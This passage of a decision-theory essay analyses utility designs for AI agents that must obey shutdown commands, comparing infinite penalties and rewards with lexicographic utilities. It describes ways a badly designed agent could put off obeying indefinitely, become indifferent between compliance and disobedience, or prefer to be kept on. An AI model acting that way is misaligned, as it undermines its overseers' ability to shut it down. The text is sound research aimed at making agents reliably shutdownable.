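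Neither infinite version satisfies Benavoli and colleagues' third desideratum, D3, which requires preferences over tasks not to depend on the shutdown state. If the command is "stay on", an agent with an infinite reward ranks the tasks when it shuts down but treats them as equal when it stays on. An agent with an infinite penalty ranks them when it stays on but treats them as equal when it shuts down. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have a reason to prefer a lexicographic utility, which ranks tasks in both cases, even though an infinite penalty keeps the agent useful while it obeys.

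The choice between reward and penalty also affects obedience when there are several commands. Suppose the agent gets an infinite reward for obeying each of three commands. Obeying all three is worth ∞ + ∞ + ∞ = ∞, but obeying only one is also worth ∞. An agent that expects to obey a later command therefore has no reason to obey the present one. If another command is always coming, the agent can put off obeying forever.

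An infinite penalty for each act of disobedience works better. Ignoring any of the three commands brings the total to −∞, so the agent obeys them all. But if it has already ignored one and that penalty counts towards its total, ignoring the others doesn't lower the total further. Combining the penalty with an infinite reward for obedience doesn't help, because obeying one command and ignoring another would be worth ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

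### Infinite costs in optimisation

Mathematicians in optimisation routinely use infinite penalties. They usually minimise a loss instead of maximising a utility, so a utility of −∞ becomes a loss of +∞. *Variational Analysis of a Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Optimization Problem* (2024) describes infinite penalties as a convenient way to encode constraints. The standard tool is the indicator function of the set of allowed options, which *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) defines as 0 for an option in the set and ∞ for any other.

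The agent's allowed options are those that obey the current command. The agent minimizes −v(x) plus the indicator function, which is 0 for allowed options and ∞ for all others. For the three tasks, this sum is 0, −4 and −10 if the agent obeys and ∞ if it doesn't, so the agent does best by obeying and doing the task worth 10. Because the indicator function adds 0 to every allowed option, it doesn't change their ranking.

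An infinite reward for obeying would be a cost of −∞. Textbooks on convex analysis exclude this case by defining a "proper" cost function as one that is finite for at least one option and never equals −∞.

The first requirement matters too, because an infinite penalty is useful only if some option satisfies the constraint. If none does, Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, assign the problem an optimal value of ∞. This is a sensible way for a mathematician to record that the problem has no solution, but a machine in operation still has to do something.

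Suppose the human orders a shutdown but the off switch is jammed. Every option now disobeys the order and incurs an infinite penalty, so the agent is indifferent between idling, doing the 10-task and doing something that causes 1000 units of damage. With a finite penalty of 12, these options would be worth −12, −2 and −1012, and the agent would do the 10-task. Its operators would probably prefer it to idle, but at least it would avoid the damage.

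A penalty can also depend on how badly an option breaks the constraint. *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* defines a distance function, which measures how far a point is from the nearest allowed one. A finite penalty proportional to this distance is smaller for a near miss than for a gross violation. In the shutdown model, the agent is either on or off, so there are no near misses. To use such a penalty, the designer would have to measure something finer, such as how many minutes late the agent shuts down or how many of its programs are still running.

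### The same absorption in ethics

Infinite totals cause the same trouble in moral philosophy. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers theories that judge an act by how it changes the total value in the world, such as the total of happiness and suffering. He argues that the universe is probably infinite and, if so, almost certainly contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of happiness or suffering, which leaves both infinite totals unchanged. These theories therefore seem to imply that ending world hunger is no better than causing a famine. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis".

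The good and the bad are both infinite here, so the net value of the world is undefined, whereas the shutdown agent's compliant options tie at ∞. This difference matters little in practice, because under the theories people should choose an act with the highest expected value, and no act has a higher value than any other.

One response Bostrom discusses is to compare worlds part by part instead of by their totals. Suppose one immortal person has 2 units of well-being every day and another has 1 unit every day. Both totals are infinite, but the first life is better over any finite set of days, so this approach ranks it higher. A similar comparison would help the shutdown agent choose between two compliant options that contain the same infinite reward and differ only in their work, which is worth 10 in one and 4 in the other.

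Bostrom also notes that people can escape Pascal's Wager by denying that they value salvation infinitely. This reply doesn't work for a theory that adds up all the value in the world, because the infinity comes from the size of the world. The designer of a shutdown agent is more like a person facing the Wager, because the designer chooses the infinite weight.

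## Infinite weights when results are uncertain

An infinite penalty for disobedience keeps an agent obedient and useful as long as the agent knows what each option will lead to. The penalty fails when every option carries some chance of non-compliance. In the extended real numbers, p × (−∞) = −∞ for every positive probability p, and adding a finite number to −∞ still gives −∞. Any option with a positive probability of non-compliance therefore has an expected utility of −∞.

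Suppose that under option A the agent does the 10-task with a one-in-a-billion risk of non-compliance, and under option B it does the 0-task with a one-in-two risk. The agent can also ignore the command outright and do the 10-task.

| Option | Risk of non-compliance | Task utility | Expected utility, penalty of 1,000 | Expected utility, infinite penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | one in a billion | 10 | just under 10 | −∞ |
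| B | one half | 0 | −500 | −∞ |
| Ignore the command | certain | 10 | −990 | −∞ |

Option A is safer and more useful than B, but the agent with the infinite penalty is indifferent among A, B and ignoring the command. When results were known, the options all tied only if none of them could comply, as when the off switch was jammed. When results are uncertain, even a remote chance of a jam makes them all tie.

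An infinite reward for obeying does no better, although it at least made the agent obey when results were known. An agent that ignores a shutdown order may still end up off, perhaps because someone cuts the power. If the chance of that is one in a billion, ignoring the order is worth 0.000000001 × ∞, which is ∞, the same as obeying.

The ties under the infinite penalty disappear only if some option carries no risk. Such an option has a finite expected utility, so it beats every option with any risk. If idling were perfectly safe, the agent would choose it over A, even if idling caused 1000 units of damage. The agent gains nothing by reducing a risk from one half to one in a billion, but it would accept any finite loss to remove the remaining one in a billion.

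It is hard to see how an agent could be entitled to a probability of exactly zero. Hájek discusses a principle called regularity, which reserves probability 0 for contradictions and probability 1 for logical truths. The usual reason for it is that an agent that gives a possibility no chance at all will go on ruling it out whatever evidence comes in. That an off switch works is not a logical truth, so an agent that follows the principle always sees some risk of failure. (Whether the agent should ignore very small risks anyway is a separate problem.)

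### When the expected utility is undefined

If a designer combines an infinite reward for obeying with an infinite penalty for disobeying, an option with a 99% chance of compliance is worth

0.99 × ∞ + 0.01 × (−∞) = ∞ − ∞,

which is undefined. The same happens at every chance of compliance strictly between 0 and 1. These options don't tie, because a tie requires two equal values and here there are none. In practice the agent is no better off. If all its options are like this, the basic choice rule of Benavoli and colleagues keeps them all, because an option without a value neither beats anything nor loses to anything.

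The problem can also arise without a reward for obeying. An agent that doesn't discount the future and may run forever can expect 10 units of work at every step, which adds up to ∞. If it also has some chance of incurring the infinite penalty, its expected utility is again ∞ − ∞. Discounting prevents this by keeping the total task utility finite, but the agent's options then tie at −∞ again.

### Pascal's Wager and the coin toss

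The argument about risk comes from the debate over Pascal's Wager. Hájek sets the Wager out with three premises. Rationality requires people to give God's existence some positive probability, it requires them to maximise expected utility, and the utilities are as follows:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers. Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. If God exists with probability p, wagering for God is worth p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂ = ∞, while wagering against God has a finite value. Even a person who thinks the chance that God exists is one in a billion should therefore wager for God.

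In 1986 the philosopher Antony Duff objected that other strategies besides wagering for God also have infinite expected utility, and Hájek developed the objection in 2003. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. This plan is worth ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is still ∞. A plan to wager only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins, is also worth ∞. Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer wagering outright to any of these plans, which decision theorists call mixed strategies. Richard Jeffrey had similarly noted in 1983 that an act with a 99% chance of heaven and an act with a 1% chance would rank equally.

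Duff also saw that the argument works without a coin, because whatever people do, they can't be certain they won't come to believe in God. In Hájek's example, someone goes for a beer instead of thinking about the Wager. There is some chance that the drinker will end up wagering for God anyway, so having the beer has infinite expected utility. If every act has the same expected utility, Hájek writes, "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless". Since practical reasoning plainly isn't useless, he concludes that decision theory can't use ∞ in this way.

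The shutdown agent is in the same position. Option B is a coin toss over whether to comply, and ignoring the command corresponds to the beer. Pascal didn't have to know the probability that God exists, because multiplying it by ∞ makes its size irrelevant. The designer found an infinite weight attractive for the same reason, since no amount of work could outweigh it at any level of risk. But this property also causes the trouble, because if the size of the probability makes no difference, the agent has no reason to make a failure less likely.

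One repair is to add a rule for breaking ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, people should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite prize. This rule favours wagering outright over tossing a coin, and it would make the shutdown agent choose A over B. Roy Sorensen objected that the rule is ad hoc, since it doesn't follow from maximising expected utility. It also leaves a tie between two options that carry the same risk, even if one does the 10-task and the other does the 4-task, so the agent needs a second rule that compares the tasks. An agent with both rules ranks its options by the chance of compliance and then by task utility, which it could do without the infinite weight.

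Another repair gives damnation a utility of −∞, as one of Hájek's later versions of the Wager does. If wagering for God guarantees salvation when God exists, and wagering against God guarantees damnation, then wagering outright is the only plan worth ∞, and the value of the coin toss is undefined. But a believer might still end up in hell. In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss describes the objection that this possibility makes the value of believing undefined too, and he answers it with richer number systems. The objection holds with ordinary ∞, and it applies directly to a shutdown agent that can't be certain of complying.

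### Rolling the die again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends the Wager against the coin-toss objection. He accepts that a mixed strategy has infinite expected utility before the result is known. But suppose an atheist decides to believe in God only if a die lands on one, and it lands on four. They are still an atheist with no prospect of the reward, so if it was rational to roll the die the first time, it is rational to roll it again, and to keep rolling until it lands on one. Since they can foresee this, Monton argues, they should skip the rolling and choose to believe.

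Hájek had already considered the losing roll in an endnote, where he claimed that the person still has infinite expected utility whatever they do next. Monton disagrees and gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500. The ticket is worth $50 before the draw and nothing after it loses.

Monton is right about the ticket, but Hájek's claim was about what the person does next. Every later act still has some chance of ending in belief, so it is still worth ∞. Monton largely concedes this at the end of his paper. He grants that his argument gives no incentive to people who might come to believe without trying, and he limits it to those for whom belief is a matter of will. He also mentions a strategy that his argument doesn't rule out. Someone can decide now to start believing in 50 years, and this plan is worth ∞ as long as they have some chance of living that long.

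The step from repeated rolling to immediate belief is also weak. A person who only maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer believing now to rolling again, because both have the same expected utility. Believing now saves time and trouble, but these gains are finite, and adding them to ∞ makes no difference.

Nor does the rolling have to end in belief. With a single die it almost certainly will, if the person can roll without limit. But a plan that uses a larger die is also worth ∞, so the person may take a larger one each time. If the dice have 4, 9, 16, 25 sides and so on, the chance of never rolling a one is

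3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …,

which approaches one half. Each roll has infinite expected utility when the person makes it, and yet they have an even chance of remaining an atheist forever.

Monton's reply helps even less with shutdown. An atheist who loses a roll can still gain the whole reward later, but an agent that gambles on an order and loses has already disobeyed it. If the penalty for disobeying is infinite, nothing the agent does afterwards can improve its total. The agent also falls under Monton's exception, because whether it ends up off never depends on its decision alone. The off switch may fail, or someone may cut the power.

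### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek also looks for a better way to represent the value of salvation. Its utility must be large enough to override every other utility in the table, whatever probability a person gives to God's existence. But a smaller chance of salvation must also be worth less than a larger one, so that wagering outright beats the coin toss. He finds several candidates that meet this second requirement, including a very large finite number and an infinite number from a richer number system.

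They all also conflict with Pascal's view that salvation is the best possible thing, because adding to salvation's value always makes it larger. If salvation is worth a million, then salvation plus one more unit is worth a million and one, and the infinite numbers in the richer systems grow in the same way. Pascal needs a utility that doesn't grow when one adds to it but does shrink when multiplied by a probability below one.

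| | Does adding 1 leave it unchanged? | Does halving leave it unchanged? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∞ in the extended real numbers | Yes | Yes |
| A large finite number, or an infinite number in a richer system | No | No |
| What Pascal needs | Yes | No |
| What the designer of a shutdown agent needs | No | No |

Hájek's dilemma for Pascal's wager depends on whether the utility of salvation changes when something is added to it or when it is multiplied by a positive probability. If neither operation changes it, the argument for wagering outright is invalid. If both do, salvation is far from the best thing possible, because there is always a larger number.

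It is hard to make salvation the best possible thing without also making a chance of it as good as certainty. Let U be the utility of salvation. Having the best possible thing twice over can't be any better, so 2U = U. Halving both sides gives U = ½U, which makes a coin toss for salvation as good as salvation itself. Pascal could avoid this by requiring only that finite additions make no difference. He could measure utility only by the chance of salvation, with one unit for certain salvation and half a unit for an even chance. Earthly pleasures would then add nothing, and the coin toss would be worth less than certain salvation. But a reward worth two units would be better than salvation, which Pascal can't accept because he takes salvation to be the best possible thing.

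Some philosophers think this requirement is too strong. In a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Rota suggests that salvation could be the best thing possible for humans as they are, even if one can imagine something greater. Sylvia Wenmackers adds that a larger number on the scale doesn't have to correspond to any reward that exists.

The designer of a shutdown agent avoids the dilemma because compliance doesn't have to be the best thing imaginable. The designer wants a weight that changes when something is added to it or when it is multiplied by a probability below 1, so that a 99% chance of complying is better than a 50% chance. This rules out ∞ but not the richer number systems.

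### The axioms that fail

An infinite weight violates continuity and independence, two of the four axioms behind expected utility. Violating continuity is part of what the designer wants, but violating independence is not.

Continuity requires some gamble between certain non-compliance and the 10-task with certain compliance to be better than the 4-task with certain compliance. But with an infinite penalty, any gamble with a chance of non-compliance is worth −∞, so no such gamble is better. With an infinite reward, the axiom fails the other way, because no gamble for the reward is worse than the middle option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who prefers salvation to one dollar and one dollar to nothing. They prefer any gamble with a chance of salvation, however small, to the dollar. Their preference switches to the dollar only when the chance drops to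 zero.

Some critics treat this as a reason to reject infinite utilities altogether. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, discusses Edward McClennen's objection that arguments like the Wager undermine themselves. They rely on maximising expected utility, but their infinite utilities seem to conflict with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which is a main reason for maximising it. Hájek replies that rationality doesn't require continuity, one of the theorem's axioms. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, also doubts this axiom, because many people think that no minor benefit justifies risking a severe harm, however unlikely the harm is.

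A designer who wants a strict priority for shutdown has to give up continuity in any case, and Benavoli and colleagues do so.

The violation of independence takes two lines to prove. The 10-task is better than the 4-task. Mix each of them, half and half, with certain non-compliance:

½ × 10 + ½ × (−∞) = −∞

½ × 4 + ½ × (−∞) = −∞

The two mixtures have equal value, although independence requires the first to be better. The proof works for any mixing probability strictly between zero and one, and it also applies to obedience itself. Obeying with the 10-task is worth 10, disobeying is worth −∞, and a coin flip between them is also worth −∞. The agent therefore prefers certain obedience to certain disobedience, but is indifferent between a 50% chance of obeying and no chance.

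Infinite weights lead to poor planning when results are uncertain. Suppose the off switch has a one-half probability of already being broken, and the agent has to choose between the 10-task and the 4-task before anyone tests it. If the switch works, the 10-task is better by 6 units. If it is broken, the agent disobeys either way and the two tasks tie. The 10-task is therefore the better choice. But both options have an expected utility of −∞, so the agent is indifferent between them and may choose the 4-task. If the test then shows that the switch works, the agent will prefer the 10-task it passed up.

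An agent can give obedience strict priority without an infinite weight. Smith notes that preferences that violate continuity but satisfy the other axioms can be represented by lexicographic utilities, which rank options by one consideration and use the next only to break ties. A strict priority therefore requires giving up only continuity, while an infinite weight gives up more.

### Absolute prohibitions and the permissiveness problem

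Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with rules that allow no exceptions. In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) ask whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. They argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of rival moral theories, but that other versions fit less easily.

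An absolute prohibition, such as a rule never to kill an innocent person, is an obvious test case. The natural way to model it is to give any outcome in which someone breaks the rule an infinite disutility, or a utility of −∞. Smith cites Colyvan and colleagues for this kind of model and for the point that infinite disutilities permit violations of continuity. He also follows them in describing each outcome so that it includes the act that brought it about. In a model that counts only deaths, killing one person to save five would count as a gain of four lives. Including the act makes the killing part of the outcome, so it can carry its own disutility. The shutdown model similarly makes the agent's shutdown state part of the act.

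Colyvan and colleagues also suggest that such a model may misrepresent why people hold to absolute prohibitions, even if it reaches the right verdicts. Someone who refuses to kill may not be comparing disutilities at all. This objection is serious for ethics but matters less to an engineer whose main concern is what the machine does.

Smith explains why an infinite disutility can seem unavoidable. If one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, and each headache adds the same finite disutility, then no finite disutility for a death is large enough, because enough headaches would add up to more. Similarly, no fixed shutdown weight is large enough for an unlimited series of tasks.

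When results are certain, the infinite disutility does its job, and the model always chooses the headaches. Under risk it breaks down. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines can cure the disease, but each may trigger a fatal reaction:

| Choice | Chance of death | Expected utility if a death is worth −∞ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First medicine | 20% | −∞ |
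| Second medicine | 1% | −∞ |
| Third medicine | 0.000001% | −∞ |
| No medicine | 100% | −∞ |

The doctor should obviously give the third medicine. The model ranks all three equally, and ranks them equally with letting the patient die.

Expected utility theory permits whichever options have the highest expected utility, even if that utility is −∞. If breaking a rule has infinite disutility and every option carries some chance of breaking it, all the options tie at −∞ and the theory permits all of them. This is the permissiveness problem, and it describes the doctor's situation better than a moral dilemma in which every choice is forbidden. Smith credits this diagnosis to Chad Lee-Stronach (2020), whose *Moral priorities under risk* defends strict moral priorities against such criticisms from decision theory.

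A program that rejects every option with any chance of disobedience would have no options left, and its designer would probably notice the first time it ran. But a program that maximises expected utility always returns an option, and if its tie-breaking rule happens to favour safe ones, it may behave well for a long time even though it places no value on safety.

Smith also points out that if one death is worth −∞, two deaths can't be worth less, so under the model a choice that kills two people is as permissible as a choice that kills one.

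Smith and Lee-Stronach blame the permissiveness problem on the infinite number, not on the idea that some considerations come first. For the doctor's choice, Smith instead proposes counting deaths on a separate, finite scale, where a death is worth −1. The three medicines then score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and giving no medicine scores −1, so the doctor must give the third medicine.

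## Lexicographic utilities

A designer can give shutdown strict priority without an infinite weight by scoring compliance and work separately. Each option then has a list of utilities, with compliance first. The agent prefers the option with the larger first entry and compares the second entries only if the first are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

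Let the first entry be 1 if the agent obeys the current command and 0 if it doesn't, and let the second entry be the task utility. The agent's options then have these values:

| | a = 0 (stays on) | a = 1 (shuts down) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a\* = 0 ("stay on") | (1, 0), (1, 4), (1, 10) | (0, 0), (0, 4), (0, 10) |
| a\* = 1 ("shut down") | (0, 0), (0, 4), (0, 10) | (1, 0), (1, 4), (1, 10) |

Obeying with the 10-task, (1, 10), beats obeying with the 4-task, (1, 4), because the first entries are equal and 10 is more than 4. Obeying with the 4-task beats disobeying with the 10-task, (0, 10), because its first entry is larger. For the same reason, (0, 1,000,000) ranks below (1, 0).

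### Proposition 7

Benavoli and colleagues propose this two-entry list after rejecting γ = ∞. They state in Proposition 7 that it represents the same preferences as the utility that adds a finite γ for compliance. Any positive number can replace the 1 in the first entry, because the agent checks only which list has the larger first entry, not by how much.

The list meets all three desiderata. When a\* = 1, every way of shutting down has a first entry of 1 and every way of staying on has a first entry of 0, so BLOCK always loses (D1). When a\* = 0, these entries swap, so CAUSE always loses (D2). The agent ranks the tasks 10, 4, 0 whether it obeys or not, and it prefers obeying whatever the task, so the list also satisfies D3, which neither version of the infinite weight did.

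The agent still puts shutdown first when it faces a series of tasks. The second entry becomes the sum of the task utilities, and (1, 0) beats (0, 10k) for any number of tasks k. The designer also doesn't need to know the scale of v(x), because tasks worth 0, 400 and 1000 lead to the same choices as tasks worth 0, 4 and 10. A finite γ had to grow with both the number of tasks and the scale of v(x).

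Proposition 7 is easy to check for a single task when the agent is certain whether it will comply. If γ is above 10, the finite model, like the list, ranks every obedient act above every disobedient one and then ranks by task utility. Uncertainty about the work doesn't change this, because v(x) is already an expected utility. But the two models can rank acts differently over longer series of tasks. A weight of 12 is too low to secure obedience when two 10-tasks are at stake, while the agent with the list still obeys, because (1, 0) ranks above (0, 20).

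The agent prioritizes only what the designer puts into the first entry. Suppose it scores 1 there for shutting down at any time. Stopping now is worth (1, 0) and doing a task worth 10 first is worth (1, 10), so the agent does the task and then faces the same choice again. If the designer discounts the first entry by δ = 0.99 per step, waiting is worth (0.99, 10) and the agent stops at once. Any δ between 0 and 1 is enough, while a finite γ had to grow with the agent's patience.

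A lexicographic utility also gives the agent back the reason to influence the human that it lost at γ = ∞. If stopping leaves the work at 0, its best compliant act is worth (1, 10) under "stay on" and (1, 0) under "shut down", so it prefers the "stay on" command. The agent is useful again because it cares about work whenever compliance is equal, but this also makes it prefer "stay on", since it can comply fully with either command.

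### Letting the human choose

In the full model of Benavoli and colleagues, the agent can also defer to a human whose judgement is noisy. With a finite γ, this noise can lead the human to choose against their own command. Suppose γ = 12 and the noise is again σ = 3. Someone who has ordered a shutdown then chooses between obedience with the 0-task, worth 12, and disobedience with the 10-task, worth 10. They choose disobedience about 32% of the time, according to the earlier formula for noisy choices.

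Benavoli and colleagues therefore add noise only to the second entry. The human then never chooses against the command and still picks the 10-task over the 4-task about 92% of the time. The researchers justify this by arguing that a preference about shutdown is simple enough for a fallible person to get right.

Their results on deferring also apply to the second entry. If the human makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than acting alone. If the human does make mistakes and the agent is certain what the human wants, deferring is never the best move. In the example, deferring is worth (1, 9.5), because the human picks the 4-task about 8% of the time, while doing the 10-task without asking is worth (1, 10). Strict priority for shutdown therefore does not by itself make the agent consult anyone about its work. An agent that is unsure of the task utilities may do better by deferring, because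 it can learn about them from the human's choice.

### Expected utility one layer at a time

When results are uncertain, the agent takes the average of each entry separately. Smith writes the expected utility of an option as a list, where the entry for layer i is

EUᵢ(x) = Σ p(w) · uᵢ(x(w)), summed over all states w.

The agent then compares these lists in lexicographic order. The average of the first entry is simply the probability of compliance.

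Under the infinite penalty, three options tied at −∞: option A, with a one-in-a-billion risk of non-compliance, option B, with a one-in-two risk, and ignoring the command. The lists separate them:

| Option | Probability of compliance | Task utility | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.999999999 | 10 | (0.999999999, 10) |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| Ignore the command | 0 | 10 | (0, 10) |

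The agent ranks A above B and B above ignoring the command. It also chooses well when its options carry the same shutdown risk. If the off switch has a 50% chance of already being broken, the 10-task is worth (0.5, 10) and the 4-task is worth (0.5, 4), so the agent does the 10-task. If the switch is certain to be jammed, every first entry is 0, so the agent decides by the second entry and still avoids the option that causes 1000 units of damage.

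Two failures are worse than one on a lexicographic scale. In Smith's version, a death is worth (−1, 0) and a mild headache (0, −1), so two deaths are worth (−2, 0). Smith denies that this makes a death infinitely worse than a headache. On his reading, headaches count only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life. "Appropriate" has to be defined separately, because an agent following the plain lexicographic rule would still give up any amount of work to remove the last one-in-a-billion risk.

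This strictness is also where Proposition 7 stops holding. Take γ = 100 and two options:

| Probability of compliance | Task utility | Value with γ = 100 | Value as a list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | (1, 0) |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99 + 10 = 109 | (0.99, 10) |

The agent with the finite weight accepts a 1% risk of non-compliance to do the 10-task. The lexicographic agent doesn't, because it prefers a compliance probability of 1 to one of 0.99. A larger finite weight would lower the risk that the first agent accepts, but not to zero. So the claimed equivalence holds for acts where compliance is certain, but no finite weight γ extends it to every lottery.

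A finite γ can match the lexicographic order if the probabilities of compliance come in steps. For example, if the agent rounds them to the nearest 0.1%, two different probabilities differ by at least 0.001, so any γ above 10,000 outweighs a gain of 10 in task utility. In a program with few options, a designer might never notice the difference between the finite weight and the lexicographic order.

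### Three limits as γ grows

The finite model can behave like the list for large γ even though γ = ∞ fails badly, because the result depends on what the designer takes the limit of. The table shows three options as γ grows: obeying with the 10-task, obeying with the 4-task, and disobeying with the 10-task.

| γ | Utilities | Utilities divided by γ | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 22, 16, 10 | 1.83, 1.33, 0.83 | first, second, third |
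| 1,000 | 1,010, 1,004, 10 | 1.01, 1.004, 0.01 | first, second, third |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010, 1,000,004, 10 | 1.00001, 1.000004, 0.00001 | first, second, third |
| Limit | ∞, ∞, 10 | 1, 1, 0 | first, second, third |

As γ goes to infinity, the utilities of both obedient options go to infinity too. An agent with γ = ∞ compares these limits, so it can't tell the tasks apart.

Dividing every utility by γ keeps the numbers finite and changes no choice while γ is finite. An option with probability of compliance q and task utility v then has the value (qγ + v)/γ, which approaches q as γ grows. The limit therefore ranks A above B, which setting γ = ∞ couldn't do. But the task term v/γ shrinks to zero, so the two obedient options tie again, this time at 1.

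The ranking keeps both. Take two options with probabilities of compliance q₁ and q₂ and task utilities v₁ and v₂. The first is better by

(q₁ − q₂)γ + (v₁ − v₂).

If q₁ is larger than q₂, this is positive for every γ above (v₂ − v₁)/(q₁ − q₂). If the two probabilities are equal, the γ term disappears and the task utilities alone determine the ranking at every γ. So as γ grows, the ranking of each pair eventually settles into the lexicographic order.

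The ranking of each pair stops changing once γ is large enough, but how large depends on the pair. Because q₁ and q₂ can be arbitrarily close, no single γ is large enough for every pair, so the lexicographic order differs from every finite model even though the finite models approach it. The trouble with an infinite weight comes from replacing the utilities with their limits before comparing them. An agent avoids it by comparing the utilities first and then taking the limit.

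### Dropping continuity and keeping independence

Melvin Hausner extended the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory to lists of utilities in 1954. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) presents a theorem of this kind alongside the classical one. When there are finitely many outcomes, an agent that satisfies all the classical axioms except continuity ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities in lexicographic order. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies those axioms, including independence, which the infinite weight violated.

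The proof constructs the layers one at a time. Suppose the only outcomes are obeying with the 10-task, obeying with the 4-task, and disobeying with the 10-task. The three probabilities in a lottery over these outcomes add up to 1, so any two determine the third, and the lotteries fill a triangle. By independence, if shifting probability in some direction improves the lottery at one point of the triangle, it does so at every point. A straight line separates the directions that improve a lottery from those that worsen it, and the first utility measures how far a lottery lies toward the better side.

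In the example, that utility is the chance of obeying. Some shifts leave it unchanged, such as moving probability from the 4-task to the 10-task. The proof then applies the same step to these shifts alone, which gives the second utility. Each step removes at least one dimension, so there are always fewer layers than outcomes. The example has six outcomes (three tasks, each with the agent obeying or disobeying), which would allow up to five layers, and the shutdown agent uses two.

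The theorem also shows which changes to the utilities leave the agent's choices the same. As in the classical theory, the designer can multiply a layer by a positive number or add a constant to it. The designer can also add any multiple of an earlier layer to a later one. For example, subtracting 1000 times the first entry from the second turns (1, 10), (1, 4) and (0, 10) into (1, −990), (1, −996) and (0, 10), which still rank in that order. The agent's preferences therefore don't determine how many units of work its obedience is worth, whereas with a finite weight it was worth γ units.

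Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives such lists more simply and traces the hierarchy to preference intervals, the gaps between better and worse options. Under Hausner's axioms, these gaps fall into classes. In the shutdown case, the gap between the 10-task and the 4-task would belong to a lower class than the gap between obeying and disobeying. Fishburn surveyed the wider field in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974).

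*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* gives a shorter derivation of a theorem of this type, starting from the classical one. It keeps some continuity inside a convex set of options, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, and treats preferences about options outside the set as incommensurable. The options under which the agent is certain to obey form a convex set, since the agent is also certain to obey under any mixture of them. Hausner's theory takes the probabilities as given, but a shutdown agent has to judge for itself how likely the off switch is to work. Fishburn and LaValle (1998) combine lexicographic utilities with a theory of such subjective probabilities.

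Giving up continuity may not be much of a loss. Blume and colleagues report the view that theorists adopted the axiom more for mathematical convenience than because it describes how people choose. They also give the economist John Chipman's example of an investor who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. According to the survey, a lexicographic utility can represent any preference defined by whether an outcome meets a constraint, and "obey the current command" is such a constraint.

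### Why a single number can't replace the list

No formula can turn each list into one real number with the same ranking once the probability of compliance can take every value from 0 to 1, so an engineer can't replace the lists with simpler single numbers. The argument is usually credited to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Suppose a real-valued utility function could represent lexicographic preferences. For each probability q, it would have to give (q, 10) a larger number than (q, 0), which leaves an interval between the two numbers. For any higher probability, both numbers would have to lie above that interval, so no two intervals would overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so each q could be matched with a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such function can exist.

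The argument needs a continuum of probabilities. If q can only be a rational number, some formula does assign the lotteries numbers that rank them correctly, but it can't be an expected utility, because an expected utility satisfies continuity and the order over all these lotteries doesn't. An agent using the formula would have to look up the number for each lottery as a whole, since averaging the numbers for the outcomes would give the wrong ranking.

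### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental policy is an example of the same two-layer utility. Under the Rio Declaration's version, states should not put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is uncertain. Critics have called the principle incoherent as a decision rule because, for example, it may forbid a set of chemicals while allowing each chemical in the set, even if the chemicals don't interact.

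Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024) describes a 2021 reply by Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches that uses two utilities. The first is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and the second measures ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of the first is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the rule is to minimise that probability and, among options that tie, maximise ordinary expected utility. Replacing "catastrophe" with "non-compliance" gives the shutdown agent's rule, with first entries of −1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The rule satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity, which answers the charge that it contradicts itself.

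Critics also argued that the principle provides no way to divide resources among several catastrophes that threaten at once. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to this problem. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the rule minimises their expected number. If they are "terminal", meaning that nothing after the first one makes a difference, it minimises the probability that any happens.

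The same choice between counting failures and treating the first as terminal arises for a shutdown agent that expects ten commands. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of ignoring all ten, and another has a 5% chance of ignoring exactly one. The expected number of ignored commands is 0.1 under the first plan and 0.05 under the second, so the second is better if failures are counted. If a single failure is terminal, the first is better because it has the lower chance of any failure. Counting also keeps the agent obedient after a failure, because each further command it ignores lowers its first entry. The terminal rule, like the infinite penalty, adds no penalty for ignoring further commands once the agent has failed.

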